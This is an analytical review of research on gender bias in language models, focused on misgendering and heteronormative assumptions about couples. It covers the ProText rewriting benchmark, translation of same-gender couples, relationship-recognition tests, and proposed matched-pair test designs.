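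Another approach is to check the text against facts about the person instead of against the source text. Hossain, Dev and Singh (2024), in *MISGENDERMENDER*, collected 3,790 texts about 30 transgender and non-binary public figures. Annotators compared each text with a profile of the person's name, gender identity, pronouns and matching gendered words, so they could tell whether a word like "her" was correct. This works for people who have made that information public. Hossain and colleagues had first surveyed 33 gender-diverse people in the United States, some of whom feared that databases of gender preferences could help others profile or target them. For a private person's note about a husband, an evaluator should probably settle for comparing the rewrite with the original.

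The label also helps identify the remedy. A model that misgenders has to copy the source more faithfully, but copying does not help with the ticket note, which contains no pronoun for its writer. The model has to find neutral wording to avoid gendering the writer.

To find out why a model chose "her", evaluators have to compare its rewrites of texts that differ only in whether they say "husband" or "wife". Counting how often the model assigns a gender doesn't show the reason.

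### Regina's husband

Kotek and colleagues list Gemini's rewrite of "Regina's spouse" as "Regina's husband" under gendered neutral nouns. The case is borderline because the source also says that Regina will be "super happy to see him".

Kotek and colleagues print the Regina rewrite next to the "salesman" one, but the cases differ because nothing in the printed extract about the salesperson indicates a gender. In Regina's text, "him" most naturally refers to the spouse, and a spouse referred to as "him" is usually called a "husband". The policy allows pronouns that match cues in the input, and it would be odd to forbid a noun that matches the same cues. Under the Microsoft definition, too, a summary makes an assumption only if the source provides no evidence for the gender, so the Regina rewrite is not gendering.

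It would be too strict to count every "husband" for a spouse called "him" as an error, just as it is too strict to count "he" for a husband. Pronouns may not settle which nouns suit a person. A non-binary person who uses "he" may dislike "husband", although Hossain and colleagues did infer masculine terms from "he" when they compiled their profiles. A cautious model would therefore keep "spouse", which has no drawback, but "husband" is still a faithful rewrite.

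If the source text did not contain the word "him", the same rewrite would be gendering, and probably a heteronormative assumption too. Gemini may have relied on that assumption even here and been right by luck. Whether it did cannot be determined from the output and does not affect how the rewrite is classified.

### The harms that researchers name

Researchers usually divide the harms of biased language systems into representational harms, which concern how a system portrays people, and allocational harms, which concern who gets money, work or other opportunities. For couples, they mainly name two representational harms, erasure and the imposition of a norm, and one allocational harm, unequal treatment in later decisions.

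Stewart and Mihalcea argue that mistranslating same-gender relationships can erase the lived experience of the people in them. Whether a rewrite does this depends on what the source stated. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) defines erasure as a de-emphasis of some target in an output that should reflect certain knowledge. To show erasure in this sense, an evaluator has to describe a better alternative and the undesirable social pattern it would reproduce less.

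The Spanish sentence clearly meets the definition, because it describes two women and the translation replaced them with a man and a woman when "her wife" was the better alternative. The ticket note is harder to classify, because it never says that the couple is two men. Liu and colleagues say that people may find it unreasonable to accuse a summary of erasing nationalities that its source never mentioned. However, "their husband" would have reflected the note equally well and kept open the possibility of two men, which "her husband" rules out.

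A single report gives little basis for calling the error erasure, but the case is much stronger across many reports. If a model always rewrites "my husband" as "her husband", no man in its reports has a husband, even though some of the writers were men with husbands. Most work on erasure looks for such patterns. Liu and colleagues encourage researchers to consider single outputs as well, which seems right when the source states the genders of both spouses.

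According to the argument about norms, a system that recognises only different-gender couples teaches or reinforces the idea that couples should be different-gender. Stewart and Mihalcea write that such systems "impose a normative bias on their users". They measured how often translations got the pronoun wrong, and they argue that these errors matter because of their effect on users.

Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, separate what a system does from the effects of what it does. In their account, a system entrenches a harmful social hierarchy when it produces the text, so the entrenchment is established by definition rather than by measurement. They say that effects on people's participation in public life cannot be measured from outputs alone and probably require studies of human behaviour over time. The same presumably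 applies to effects on what readers believe about couples. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) similarly treats representational harms as theoretical constructs that researchers can only infer from what they can observe.

The captioning study also lists the harm of denying people the opportunity to identify themselves, which occurs when a system imposes an identity category on someone without their consent, even if the category is correct. Corvi and colleagues attribute this harm to placing people in social groups and say it does not require a stereotype. By this standard, "her husband" wrongs a woman who never gave her gender. Most women with husbands would probably not notice, so the complaint seems weak for them, but it is more serious for someone who left their gender out on purpose.

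The evidence for unequal treatment is mostly hypothetical. Sancheti, An and Rudinger (2024), in *On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction*, imagine an advertising system that finds married couples through their social media posts and offers them cheap home loans. If its model failed to recognise same-gender marriages, those couples would never see the offer. Sancheti and colleagues measured an earlier step, finding that models are less likely to recognise a conversation as romantic when both names suggest the same gender. *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026), a study of gender bias in models that make decisions, states that a less favourable answer for one gender becomes an allocational harm if an application acts on it.

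In *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, Levy, Adler and colleagues (2024) gave 13 models short accounts of disagreements between spouses, such as whether one of them should stay at home with the children, and asked who was right. They then swapped the names and compared the answers. The models tended to side with the partner who had a woman's name. Couples with two women's names served only as a baseline, because both partners belong to the same group. The study does not test whether models treat same-gender couples worse than others.

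## The ProText test of rewriting

ProText is the main direct evidence on how models rewrite texts about couples, although Kotek and colleagues designed it for a broader purpose. It shows that two models, both now old, made errors about couples, but not how often, because its main scores leave out most of these errors.

### The texts

Kotek and colleagues paid 100 native English speakers from Ireland, India and the United States to write 640 texts. These are mostly messages, emails and notes, and they average 66 words. Each writer received a combination of three specifications for the main person.

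| Specification | Options |
|---|---|
| Kind of noun | Name (200 texts), occupation (180), title (130), kinship term (130) |
| Stereotype attached to the noun | Male, female, neutral |
| Pronouns for the main person | He, she, they, none |

The writers picked a noun from a prepared list, such as "Amelia", "firefighter" or "wife", and were otherwise free to write anything harmless. The researchers encouraged slang, sarcasm, emojis and run-on sentences, so the texts read more like real messages than the template sentences in WinoBias. One writer had to combine a stereotypically male occupation with "she" and wrote a text assuring colleagues that the firefighter was ready for the next day's drill. Another had to combine a stereotypically female title with "they" and wrote about the death of a favourite teacher, Miss Wren.

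Some specifications led to stilted prose. In a text that had to avoid pronouns for Leslie, the name appears four times in four sentences, one of which begins "I have some things to give Leslie". Anyone rewriting this as journalism would want to replace some of those names, and a pronoun is the easiest replacement. Models may therefore add gendered pronouns to these texts more often than to messages written without such a rule.

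The researchers left out names, titles and kinship terms that clash with the pronoun, such as "mom" with "he", because the writers found them confusing. Only the occupation texts include such clashes, with 20 that use "she" for a stereotypically male job and 20 that use "he" for a stereotypically female one.

Only some of the 130 kinship texts are about couples, because the list of kinship terms also includes parents, children and siblings. "Husband", "wife", "partner" and "spouse" make up only about a quarter of the relationships on it. If the writers had chosen evenly, a little over 30 texts would have a spouse or partner as the main person. Couples also appear in other texts, because the writers could mention anyone they liked. The message about Emma, who has broken up with the narrator, is probably one of the 200 texts about a named person, since the printed part contains no word for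 a partner. Kotek and colleagues do not say how many of the 640 texts mention a couple.

### The rewrites and the main results

In late April 2025 the researchers gave each of the 640 texts to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash with two requests, "Transform this passage into a journalistic writing style" and "Rewrite the text to make it more humorous". This produced 2,560 rewrites. They made each request in a separate session so that one text could not influence the next. If a model offered several versions, they scored only the first.

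The journalistic request encourages reported speech and descriptions of people, whereas the humorous one doesn't require a change in point of view. But Kotek and colleagues found that the models handled gender similarly under both. This makes sense for the main person, who is usually described in the third person already. The main results don't cover narrators, and the similarity may not hold for them, because a narrator can remain "I" in a joke but rarely in a news report.

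When the source used "he" or "she" for the main person, the models changed that person's gender in fewer than 5% of rewrites for each of the four kinds of noun. This is a good result, but most of these texts were easy because the noun was neutral or associated with the same gender as the pronoun. Of the 180 name and occupation texts with "he" or "she", only 40 tested whether a model would follow the pronoun against a stereotype, because they described people in jobs associated with the other gender.

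The combinations missing from ProText can be hard for some models. In *Do They Understand Them?*, Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025) asked five models to infer a person's gender from the pronouns in a sentence, with a choice of male, female and non-binary. When a sentence used "he" for a person with a woman's name, Claude 4 Sonnet answered correctly 41.7% of the time. GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time, so including such names might have made little difference to GPT-4o's ProText results.

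The models did much worse when the source used "they" or no pronoun for the main person. They often introduced "he" or "she". When the noun carried a stereotype, the new pronoun followed it, so a nurse tended to become "she" and a doctor "he". For nouns with no strong stereotype, such as "artist", the models chose "he" more often than "she". According to Kotek, models are now less likely to misgender people than earlier models were, but much more likely to assign them a gender.

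In two rewrites, the models introduced gendered pronouns that the source did not use. One source described a social worker's visit without using a pronoun for the social worker. Gemini's humorous version said the visitor graced the family "with her presence" and later called her "the nice lady". The other source used "they" for a Mrs. Thompson throughout, including in a remark by a colleague called Jenny. GPT-4o's journalistic version used "she" in its own sentences but kept "they" in the quotation from Jenny. The model could evidently copy "they", so the error arose in the sentences it had to compose.

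### Why kinship terms scored badly

Errors were most common with titles and kinship terms and least common with occupations. Kotek suggests that developers have reduced the bias for occupations because the established tests include so many of them, and that this improvement has not carried over to words like "Mrs." and "husband". Kotek acknowledges that these words may simply be more strongly associated with a gender than occupations are.

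The scoring rules probably contribute too, because a strict reading of the ProText policy counts "he" for a husband as an error if the source used no pronoun for him. Models have many chances to make this harmless error in texts with kinship terms and titles. Without separate counts for "husband" and "spouse", nobody can tell how much of the difference these errors explain.

The high error rate for kinship terms does not show that models make heteronormative assumptions. These terms include "husband" and "wife", but also "sister" and "father", and in a text about a husband the score measures which pronoun the model uses for him. The heteronormative assumption in "her husband" is that his spouse is a woman, and the main results leave out the spouse.

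The main results probably still include some errors about couples. If the main person is "my spouse", with no pronoun, and the rewrite says "he", the output counts as gendering. The error might come from an assumption that the narrator is a woman with a husband, or from the models' general preference for "he". The main results combine such cases with all other errors about kinship terms.

### How many errors concerned couples

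The additional errors that Kotek and colleagues noticed, including those about couples, amount to 2.2% of "the data". This more likely means about 56 of the 2,560 rewrites than 14 of the 640 source texts. The researchers print 13 of these errors, each from a different text, as illustrations, which would be an odd description if there were only 14.

The researchers do not report how many of the 56 were about couples. Three of the printed examples are under the heading about heteronormativity and the other ten are under different headings, so the number should be between 3 and about 46, or 0.1% to 1.8% of all rewrites. This range assumes that the reviewers found every case, and the researchers describe part of this material as anecdotal.

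The useful figure is the share of rewrites with an error among those whose source mentions a couple. A percentage of all rewrites would not be very useful, because most of the texts mention no couple. Suppose that 50 of the 640 texts do. They would account for 200 rewrites, and 3 to 46 errors would mean a rate of 1.5% to 23%. The 50 is invented, and a different guess would change both ends of the range, but the 2.2% is clearly neither the rate of heteronormative errors nor an upper limit on it.

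### The claim about explicit pronouns

None of the printed examples supports the researchers' conclusion that errors despite an explicit "he" or "she" happened only to enforce heteronormative assumptions. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with their reported error rate of under 5% for main persons. They say they left the heteronormative cases out of that rate, so any errors remaining in it should be of another kind. The 180 name and occupation texts with "he" or "she" produced 720 rewrites, so a rate just below 5% would allow up to 35 errors. For the conclusion to hold, all of these would have to involve a couple.

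The true rate may be so close to zero that the conclusion refers only to the additional errors. Or the researchers may have found heteronormative errors among the main persons and mentioned them only in the conclusion. A list of the rewrites that changed an explicit "he" or "she" would show which explanation is right. Until one is available, the claim is a reason to test explicitly gendered couples but should not count as a finding that models misgender them.

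### What the LLM judge could find

Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the rewrites in the first round of scoring. It received the source text, the rewrite and the three specifications, and had to report whether the rewrite used "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun for the main person. It had to ignore gendered nouns and pronouns for other people, including the narrator.

A judge that followed these instructions perfectly would have passed all three of the printed rewrites about couples:

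- **Eli.** The main person is apparently the husband, and "her husband arrived home" contains no pronoun for him. The source extract had none either.
- **Emma.** The phrase "his partner, Emma" contains no pronoun for Emma, and "his" belongs to the narrator.
- **Kelsey.** The rewrite keeps "her" for Kelsey. The narrator's "an honest man" contains no pronoun, and the narrator is not the main person.

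The researchers could only have found these errors by reading the rewrites, so the quality of the evidence on couples depends on how carefully they read about people they were not scoring. They checked all of the judge's labels by hand, but they do not describe a separate search for couples or report how often two human reviewers agreed about a couple.

The judge was unreliable even within its narrow task. The table compares its labels with the human ones. Precision is the share of the judge's labels that the humans confirmed, and recall is the share of the human labels that the judge also gave.

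| Pronoun for the main person | Precision | Recall | Rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0.91 | 0.73 | 684 |
| He | 0.78 | 0.71 | 598 |
| They | 0.89 | 0.67 | 755 |
| None | 0.43 | 0.73 | 516 |
| All | 0.78 | 0.71 | 2,553 |

The total is seven short of 2,560, and the researchers don't explain the difference. The overall recall means the judge agreed with the humans on about 71% of the rewrites.

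The low precision for "none" matters most. When the judge reported that a rewrite used no pronoun for the main person, it was wrong more often than right. It correctly labelled about 377 rewrites as "none" (0.73 × 516). If those were 43% of all its "none" labels, it gave that label about 876 times, and about 500 of those rewrites contained a pronoun for the main person.

These mistakes would have made the models look better than they were. If a rewrite adds "she" for a nurse and the judge reports "none", the rewrite counts as correct. The main results therefore needed manual review, and rerunning ProText with the judge alone would probably undercount gendering.

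Kotek and colleagues attribute the poor result for "none" to second characters, whom writers often added to texts that had no pronouns for the main person. The judge may have assigned a second character's "she" to the main person. Texts about couples nearly always contain a second person, so this judge is likely to do worst on them, even with instructions to score everybody.

### When methods of scoring disagree

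Other ways of measuring misgendering also have problems. Subramonian and colleagues compared two common methods on six open models from the Llama, OLMo and Mixtral families. The first method fills a gap in a sentence with each possible pronoun and checks which version the model assigns the highest probability. The second lets the model continue a text freely and checks the first pronoun it writes. The researchers converted three existing datasets so that both methods could score the same cases.

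The two methods gave conflicting verdicts on 20.2% of the cases. Two unrelated tests could conflict about as rarely if models passed both easily. For example, if each test passed a random 90% of cases, they would conflict on 18% (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). On one of the datasets, the correlation between the two verdicts was between −0.05 and 0.18 for every model and pronoun, where 0 means no relationship. Whether a model chose the right pronoun for a gap was therefore a poor predictor of what it would write about the same person.

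It is sensible to test rewriting by scoring actual rewrites, as ProText does, because results from gap-filling tests can differ. Tang and colleagues gave models a statement of somebody's pronouns and then a sentence with a gap, and GPT-4o filled the gap correctly 98.2% of the time when the pronoun was "they". Yet the same model, though perhaps not the same version, changed Mrs. Thompson's pronoun from "they" to "she" when it rewrote the note about her. The statement of pronouns probably helped in the gap-filling test, because it made clear that "they" was the person's pronoun and not merely a way to avoid choosing one.

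Inferring a person's gender from the first pronoun in a continuation would also work badly for texts about couples. Subramonian and colleagues warn that this pronoun may refer to somebody else. In "Leslie's husband said he would drive", a program that assigned "he" to Leslie would record Leslie as male, though the sentence doesn't indicate Leslie's gender.

### Old models and the lack of a rerun

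GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are old models. OpenAI and Google have released several generations since April 2025, and nobody appears to have published ProText results for models from 2026.

Kotek says that reviewers first asked why the team had not tried more models and requests, and that this is the main reason the paper is still a preprint. Kotek agrees that the team should test more but is confident that the results would be the same. That is plausible for broad patterns such as the preference for stereotypical pronouns, which many researchers have found in other tests. It is less convincing for couples, because the existing results are a few examples, with no rate that a new test could confirm.

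Some newer results suggest that gender defaults have changed in at least one kind of writing. University of Washington researchers asked six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, for stories about animals and collected 23,800 responses (University of Washington, 2026). The animal was neutral or had no gender in 57% of the responses, male in 41% and female in 2%. Melanie Walsh, the senior author, suspects that AI companies use neutral wording to avoid gender bias in ambiguous cases, although outsiders cannot check this.

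If developers have encouraged neutral wording in general, newer models may also write "their husband" more often when they rewrite a note. But inventing a fox for a story is very different from rewriting a note about a person with a husband, and GPT-4o was also among the six models. The stories are a good reason to rerun ProText, but they are weak evidence about how the results would change.

### A test that would give a rate

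A better test would ask a model to rewrite matched versions of texts such as the ticket note as third-person reports. The versions could begin with "My husband", "My wife" or "My spouse". The "My spouse" version would be a control, showing which gender the model gives the narrator when the text doesn't indicate either person's gender.

A model's choice of pronoun can depend on another person's gender even when the two are not a couple. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) asked open models to choose "he" or "she" for people such as a mechanic who calls a customer about a repair. They then added a sentence that gave the customer's gender but not the mechanic's. The customer's pronoun became the best predictor of the pronoun the models chose for the mechanic, ahead of stereotypes about the role. Depending on the model, 19% to 52%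 of the sentence pairs showed a dependence that general shifts, such as repeating the customer's pronoun, could not explain.

A husband's gender could affect the narrator's pronoun in the same way even if the model assumes nothing about marriage. The test therefore also needs versions that begin with "My brother" and "My sister". The percentages below are invented to show the calculation.

| Beginning of the note | Reports that call the narrator "she" |
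|---|---|
| My husband | 40% |
| My wife | 10% |
| My spouse | 20% |
| My brother | 15% |
| My sister | 20% |

Changing "wife" to "husband" raises the share of "she" by 30 percentage points. Changing "sister" to "brother" lowers it by 5 points, which suggests a slight tendency to give the narrator the relative's gender. The effect specific to couples is the difference between the two:

(40 − 10) − (15 − 20) = 35 percentage points

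A general preference for "he" would affect all the versions equally, so it would not produce this result. The researchers should make the same calculation for "he", because a model could also respond to "husband" by replacing "he" with neutral wording.

Another set of texts should state both partners' genders, to test whether models change them. It should cover all four pairings of men and women, using a neutral name such as Sam, and include versions in which one partner is "they". Simply comparing error rates would be misleading, because when both partners share a pronoun, the rewrite doesn't show whether the model has confused them.

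| Couple in the source | If the model confuses the partners | If the model assumes a man and a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Sam (he) and his husband | No visible error | One partner becomes a woman |
| Sam (she) and her wife | No visible error | One partner becomes a man |
| Sam (he) and his wife | One or both genders change | No error |
| Sam (she) and her husband | One or both genders change | No error |

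A model that confuses people with each other could therefore look worse on different-gender couples even while making heteronormative errors about same-gender couples. The results should include how many same-gender couples the model changed into a man and a woman, and how many different-gender couples it changed into two men or two women.

For each rewrite, reviewers would score the narrator, both partners and anyone else separately, counting gendered nouns such as "groom" as well as pronouns. They would also record whether the rewrite referred to each person in the third person, because pooling jokes that keep "I" with news reports would make the error look rarer than it is. An LLM judge could do a first pass if the researchers published its precision and recall for narrators and partners as well as main persons.

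Measuring the error rate precisely also takes many rewrites. If the true rate were 5%, estimating it to within two percentage points either way with 95% confidence would take about 456 rewrites (1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.02²). The researchers would need many different notes, because twenty rewrites of the same note would not count as twenty independent cases.

Kotek and colleagues left out texts with several important people because their writers found that condition confusing, but they recommend adding it. Researchers could write the matched versions themselves or make them by changing "husband" to "wife" in the existing texts and correcting the pronouns. They could also get a first estimate for the two old models by scoring both partners in the four existing rewrites of each ProText source that mentions a couple.

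## Tests that change only the genders of the couple

In a matched test, researchers take a text about two people, change only the words that show their genders, and compare what a model does with each version. The plot, jobs and writing style stay the same, so they cannot explain any difference in the results. Researchers have run such tests on translation, on recognising relationships and on judging who is at fault, but nobody appears to have run one on rewriting.

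Testing an assumption about couples requires varying both partners' genders. If only a man's wife is changed to a husband, a model's rewrite may differ because the partner is now a man or because the couple is now two men. Researchers can separate these effects by using all four versions of the text: a man with a wife, a man with a husband, a woman with a husband, and a woman with a wife.

| | Partner is a woman | Partner is a man |
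|---|---|---|
| Narrator is a woman | Same-gender couple | Different-gender couple |
| Narrator is a man | Different-gender couple | Same-gender couple |

Researchers average the results for the two same-gender couples and for the two different-gender couples, then subtract one average from the other. Suppose a model rates a text as slightly more romantic for every woman in it. Each average covers two women and two men, so this tendency adds the same amount to both and disappears in the subtraction. The remaining difference is the effect of whether the partners share a gender.

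Models also change their answers when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1 a set of 919 medical questions, then swapped the patient's gender in each. The model changed 14.9% of its answers, but it also changed 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence, so the swap provided almost no evidence about the effect of gender. They recommend comparing every swap with a harmless rewording that changes about as many words. The direction of the changes also matters, because random changes should not go mostly one way. Yang and colleagues did find a small gender bias, consistently in one direction, when they tested how a model guesses people's occupations from short biographies.

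Neither of the two main tests on couples includes a paraphrase for comparison, so their best evidence is a consistent shift towards couples of a man and a woman. Both tests date from 2024 and used older systems, so their percentages are out of date, but their designs would work on any current model.

### Translating "her wife"

In translation, as in rewriting, the system receives a complete text and should keep its facts. Stewart and Mihalcea chose source sentences whose grammar shows both partners' genders, such as "la abogada besó a su esposa" ("the lawyer kissed her wife").

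The sentence is hard to translate because "su" can mean "his" or "her". The feminine "abogada" at the start of the sentence shows that the correct translation is "her wife", whereas "esposa", the word next to "su", gives only the partner's gender. A system that instead chooses the pronoun that usually comes before "wife" writes "his wife" and contradicts the source, as Google Translate did in November 2023.

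French and Italian pose the same problem. Their possessives do vary by gender, but they agree with the partner rather than the person who has the partner, so "sa femme" can mean "his wife" or "her wife".

Stewart and Mihalcea built their sentences from three lists:

- **Subjects:** 50 jobs, each in a masculine and a feminine form, which makes 100 nouns.
- **Templates:** five statements, in which somebody meets a partner on a date, kisses, marries or lives with the partner, or has a child with the partner.
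- **Partners:** six nouns, for a boyfriend, girlfriend, fiancé, fiancée, husband and wife.

Every combination gives 100 × 5 × 6 = 3,000 sentences per language, half of them about same-gender couples. Some languages had slightly fewer, because a noun such as the French "l'analyste" is identical for men and women. Stewart and Mihalcea translated the sentences into English with Google, Amazon and Microsoft's services, and counted a translation as correct if "his" or "her" matched the gender of the subject noun.

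All three services did worse on same-gender couples than on different-gender couples. Amazon's did best on same-gender couples, with 51% correct, but it got 100% on different-gender couples. Random guessing would have scored about 50% on both, so it doesn't explain Amazon's results.

| How a system chooses "his" or "her" | Different-gender couples | Same-gender couples |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the subject noun | 100% | 100% |
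| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Always writes "his" | 50% | 50% |
| Copies the partner's gender | 0% | 100% |
| Uses the opposite of the partner's gender | 100% | 0% |
| Amazon's actual result | 100% | 51% |

Amazon's result fits a system that matched the pronoun to the subject noun about half the time and otherwise used the pronoun for the gender opposite to the partner's. If the system had confused the two people, it would have made errors only about different-gender couples, not same-gender ones. A preference for "his" would have caused errors about both kinds of couple.

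An average can hide this failure. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (Manna, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter score, Minimal Pair Accuracy, which credits a system only if its translation changes correctly when the gender cue changes. In its tests on sentences about individuals, such as a housekeeper whom the English source calls "he", translation models did not use the cue in most cases. For couples, a suitable pair would be "la abogada besó a su esposa" and "el abogado besó a su esposa", which differ only in the lawyer's gender. Amazon averages about 76% over both kinds of couple but would score only 51% on such pairs, because it fails a pair whenever it fails the same-gender sentence.

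### Why wives did worse than fiancées

The word for the partner strongly affected whether a translation used the correct pronoun. Stewart and Mihalcea fitted a logistic regression to 11,070 translations of same-gender sentences to estimate how each feature of a sentence changed the odds of a correct pronoun (the probability of getting it right divided by the probability of getting it wrong). The coefficient for "husband" or "wife" was −2.98 relative to "fiancé" or "fiancée", which means the odds were about a twentieth as high (e^−2.98 ≈ 0.05).

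That does not mean the accuracy is a twentieth as high. The regression's other coefficients can be used to work out a specific case, in which Amazon translates a French sentence about a woman whose job is average in pay, age and share of women.

| Her partner | Odds of "her" | Probability of "her" |
|---|---|---|
| Fiancée | 3.70 | 79% |
| Girlfriend | 2.49 | 71% |
| Wife | 0.19 | 16% |

Every row describes a couple of two women. If the errors came only from an assumption that couples are a man and a woman, they should appear with a fiancée as well as a wife. A better explanation is that "his wife" and "her husband" are very common phrases, and the system produced them even when the source ruled them out. Stewart and Mihalcea suspect that the translation systems favoured fluency over faithfulness. This supports the simpler account of "her husband" in a rewritten note, in which the model produces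 a familiar phrase without inferring anything about the narrator. The support is only indirect, because a translation service from 2023 and a chatbot may fail for different reasons.

Google's odds of producing a correct pronoun were about half of Amazon's, and Microsoft's were about a fifth of Amazon's. The odds were highest for Spanish sentences and lowest for Italian ones. They were about 43% lower for couples of two men than for couples of two women. A general preference for masculine pronouns cannot explain that difference, because it would have raised the odds for men with husbands and lowered them for women with wives.

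Some of the apparent errors about men may not be errors, because a woman can be called "el abogado" and "her boyfriend" is therefore sometimes a correct translation. This explanation is less plausible for feminine nouns such as "abogada", so the errors about women are stronger evidence.

Accuracy also varied by occupation, from 15% for same-gender sentences about a judge to 66% for an athlete. It tended to be slightly lower for jobs with higher pay, older workers or more women. Stewart and Mihalcea had thought accuracy might be higher for jobs with more women. To explain the opposite result, they suggest that a job such as secretary may be associated with traditional phrases like "her husband". I wouldn't put much weight on these patterns, because the regression treats thousands of sentences about at most 50 jobs as separate pieces of evidence. The figures on pay, age and gender also come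 from the United States, although the sentences are in French, Italian and Spanish.

### Film dialogues with the names changed

In translation, the word "esposa" ("wife") specifies the relationship, so a system biased toward different-gender couples has to change someone's gender to produce one. When a text specifies two people's genders but not their relationship, the same bias can make a model fail to identify a same-gender couple. Sancheti and colleagues tested this by showing models dialogues from film scripts and asking how the two speakers were related.

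The models were Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. They had to choose from 13 relationships, including siblings, roommates and opponents. Sancheti and colleagues counted "spouse", "lovers" and "courtship" as romantic and the rest as non-romantic.

They began with 327 dialogues between a man and a woman. For the main comparison, they kept the 271 without explicit gender cues such as "sir" or "father", so that a new name would not contradict the script. They then replaced the characters' names with pairs from lists of up to 30 names, one list for each of four groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White). The names ranged from those only men have, such as Zoltan, to those only women have, such as Margarete, with names like Campbell in between. A list of 30 gave 870 ordered pairs of names to test in every dialogue.

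The main measure was recall, the share of romantic dialogues that the model recognised as romantic. Recall was lower when both names suggested the same gender, and lowest for two men. Precision, the share of dialogues labelled romantic that really were, hardly changed with the names. For Llama 2 7B, it stayed between 0.78 and 0.84.

To test how well the models identified romantic relationships from the dialogue alone, the researchers replaced the names with "X" and "Y". Recall was 0.69 for Llama 2 7B, but only 0.30 for the larger Llama and 0.20 for Mistral, so these two missed most romantic relationships even when no names could affect the result. They showed similar patterns when the names changed, but because they did so poorly on the basic task, their results are weak evidence about subtler effects.

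Sancheti and colleagues also replaced only one name with "X". Llama 2 7B recognised romance slightly more often when the remaining name was a woman's. With White names, for example, recall was 0.69 for a woman's name and 0.64 for a man's when the researchers kept the gender of the original speaker. The model may have associated women with romance, which would help explain why it did worst with pairs of men, but not why it did worse with two women than with a woman and a man.

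A further experiment tested whether Llama 2 7B detects gender from first names at all. The researchers took the model's embeddings (the numbers that represent a name in its context) for 80 names, trained a classifier to predict gender from them, and tested it on names left out of its training.

| Group of names | Accuracy in predicting gender | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|
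| White | 99.9% | 53.9% |
| Black | 96.4% | 54.2% |
| Hispanic | 80.5% | 54.2% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 54.2% |

For Asian names, the classifier did no better than the simple baseline. The difference in recall between two women and a different-gender couple was also smaller for Asian and Hispanic names than for White and Black ones, as would be expected if the genders the model associated with the speakers' names caused the difference. However, each group had only 20 names, and the classifier's accuracy for Asian and Hispanic names varied a lot with the names in the test. Because the classifier is a probe, it also cannot show that the model used the information about gender.

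### Whether the dialogues were a fair test

Screenwriters wrote all the romantic dialogues in the test data for a man and a woman. If men and women in films speak differently, giving both speakers men's names puts a man's name on lines written for a woman. That mismatch might make the model less likely to identify the relationship as romantic, even if it would otherwise recognize two men as a couple.

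Sancheti and colleagues reply with a comparison already in their design, in which they swapped the man's and woman's names so that each spoke the other's lines. Recall stayed about the same. A swapped couple has two mismatched speakers and a same-gender couple has only one, so a mismatch between speaker and style cannot explain much of the drop.

I think this reply answers the objection about style but leaves another unanswered. A scene can imply that a couple is a man and a woman without showing which speaker is which, for instance if they are arguing about an accidental pregnancy. Such a scene stays plausible if the names are swapped, but not if both speakers are given men's names. The researchers removed explicit gender cues by hand, but they accept that subtler ones may remain and that same-gender couples may speak to each other differently from the couples in the data.

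A better test would also include scenes that screenwriters wrote for same-gender couples, and give one speaker a name of the other gender. If the model then recognised more romance, the script could not be the cause.

Using the names as evidence is also defensible, because two men talking in a film are seldom a couple and the model had to choose a relationship, whereas someone writing a summary can leave the question open. But a name should matter less when the dialogue makes the relationship clearer. Sancheti and colleagues print a conversation between spouses that Llama 2 7B classified as romantic when the speakers had a man's and a woman's name, but not when both names were of the same gender.

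A model could make a similar mistake in rewriting and turn two wives into friends or roommates. Every pronoun might still be correct, so an evaluation such as ProText, which scores the pronouns of one person, would not detect the change. A test of rewriting should also check whether the new text still describes the two people as a couple.

### Swaps that keep the couple's form

Researchers who study another question often want to keep the couple from affecting their results. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) tested whether models judge women more favourably than men. They took 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o rewrote each post in four versions, varying the genders of the narrator and the other person. Four models then judged whether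 the narrator was to blame.

Suppose a man with a wife writes a post about a quarrel with his sister. If the rewrite changes only the narrator's gender, the post is now about a woman with a wife. A different verdict from the model could then be due to the narrator's gender or to the couple now being same-sex. Sharma and colleagues avoid this by instructing GPT-4o to change the partner's gender whenever it changes the narrator's, and otherwise to leave the partner unchanged. The man with a wife becomes a woman with a husband, and a man with a husband would become a woman with a wife.

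The rule changes the narrator's gender without changing whether the couple share a gender. To do so, it also changes the partner's gender, which is reasonable when the partner is a minor figure in a quarrel with somebody else. But under this rule, no version of the quarrel with the sister turns a different-gender couple into a same-gender one, so even if a model were much harsher on women with wives, these versions could not show it.

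The rule does not apply when the narrator's partner is the other person in the conflict. The partner then takes whichever gender the version requires. In one post, a man complains that his boyfriend drops used contact lenses all over the house. In the other versions, a woman complains about her girlfriend, a woman about her boyfriend, and a man about his girlfriend. A test of couples needs these four versions, but they create a problem for the researchers' own question, because changing one person's gender also changes whether the couple is same-sex or different-sex.

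Sharma and colleagues pointed this out and repeated their analysis on 6,855 posts that were clearly not about romantic partners. All four models were still more likely to blame narrators when the other person was a woman, although for Llama-70B the increase in the odds fell from about 8-fold to 4-fold. Three of the four models were also still significantly more lenient towards female narrators.

This answers the question about women, but it removes the posts about couples. The full analysis also compares pairs of the same gender with pairs of different genders. The difference was small and not statistically significant in any model. But this comparison combines romantic partners with siblings, friends and colleagues, so an effect limited to couples could easily go undetected. Repeating the calculation for romantic partners only would be a useful test, and the researchers already have the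 necessary rewrites.

The study also shows that it is hard to change only gender. If a man's pregnant wife becomes a husband, GPT-4o has instructions to make the narrator pregnant instead and to give the narrator the wife's exhaustion and back pain, so the two versions also differ in who is pregnant. GPT-4o could also refuse a swap that made the story illogical.

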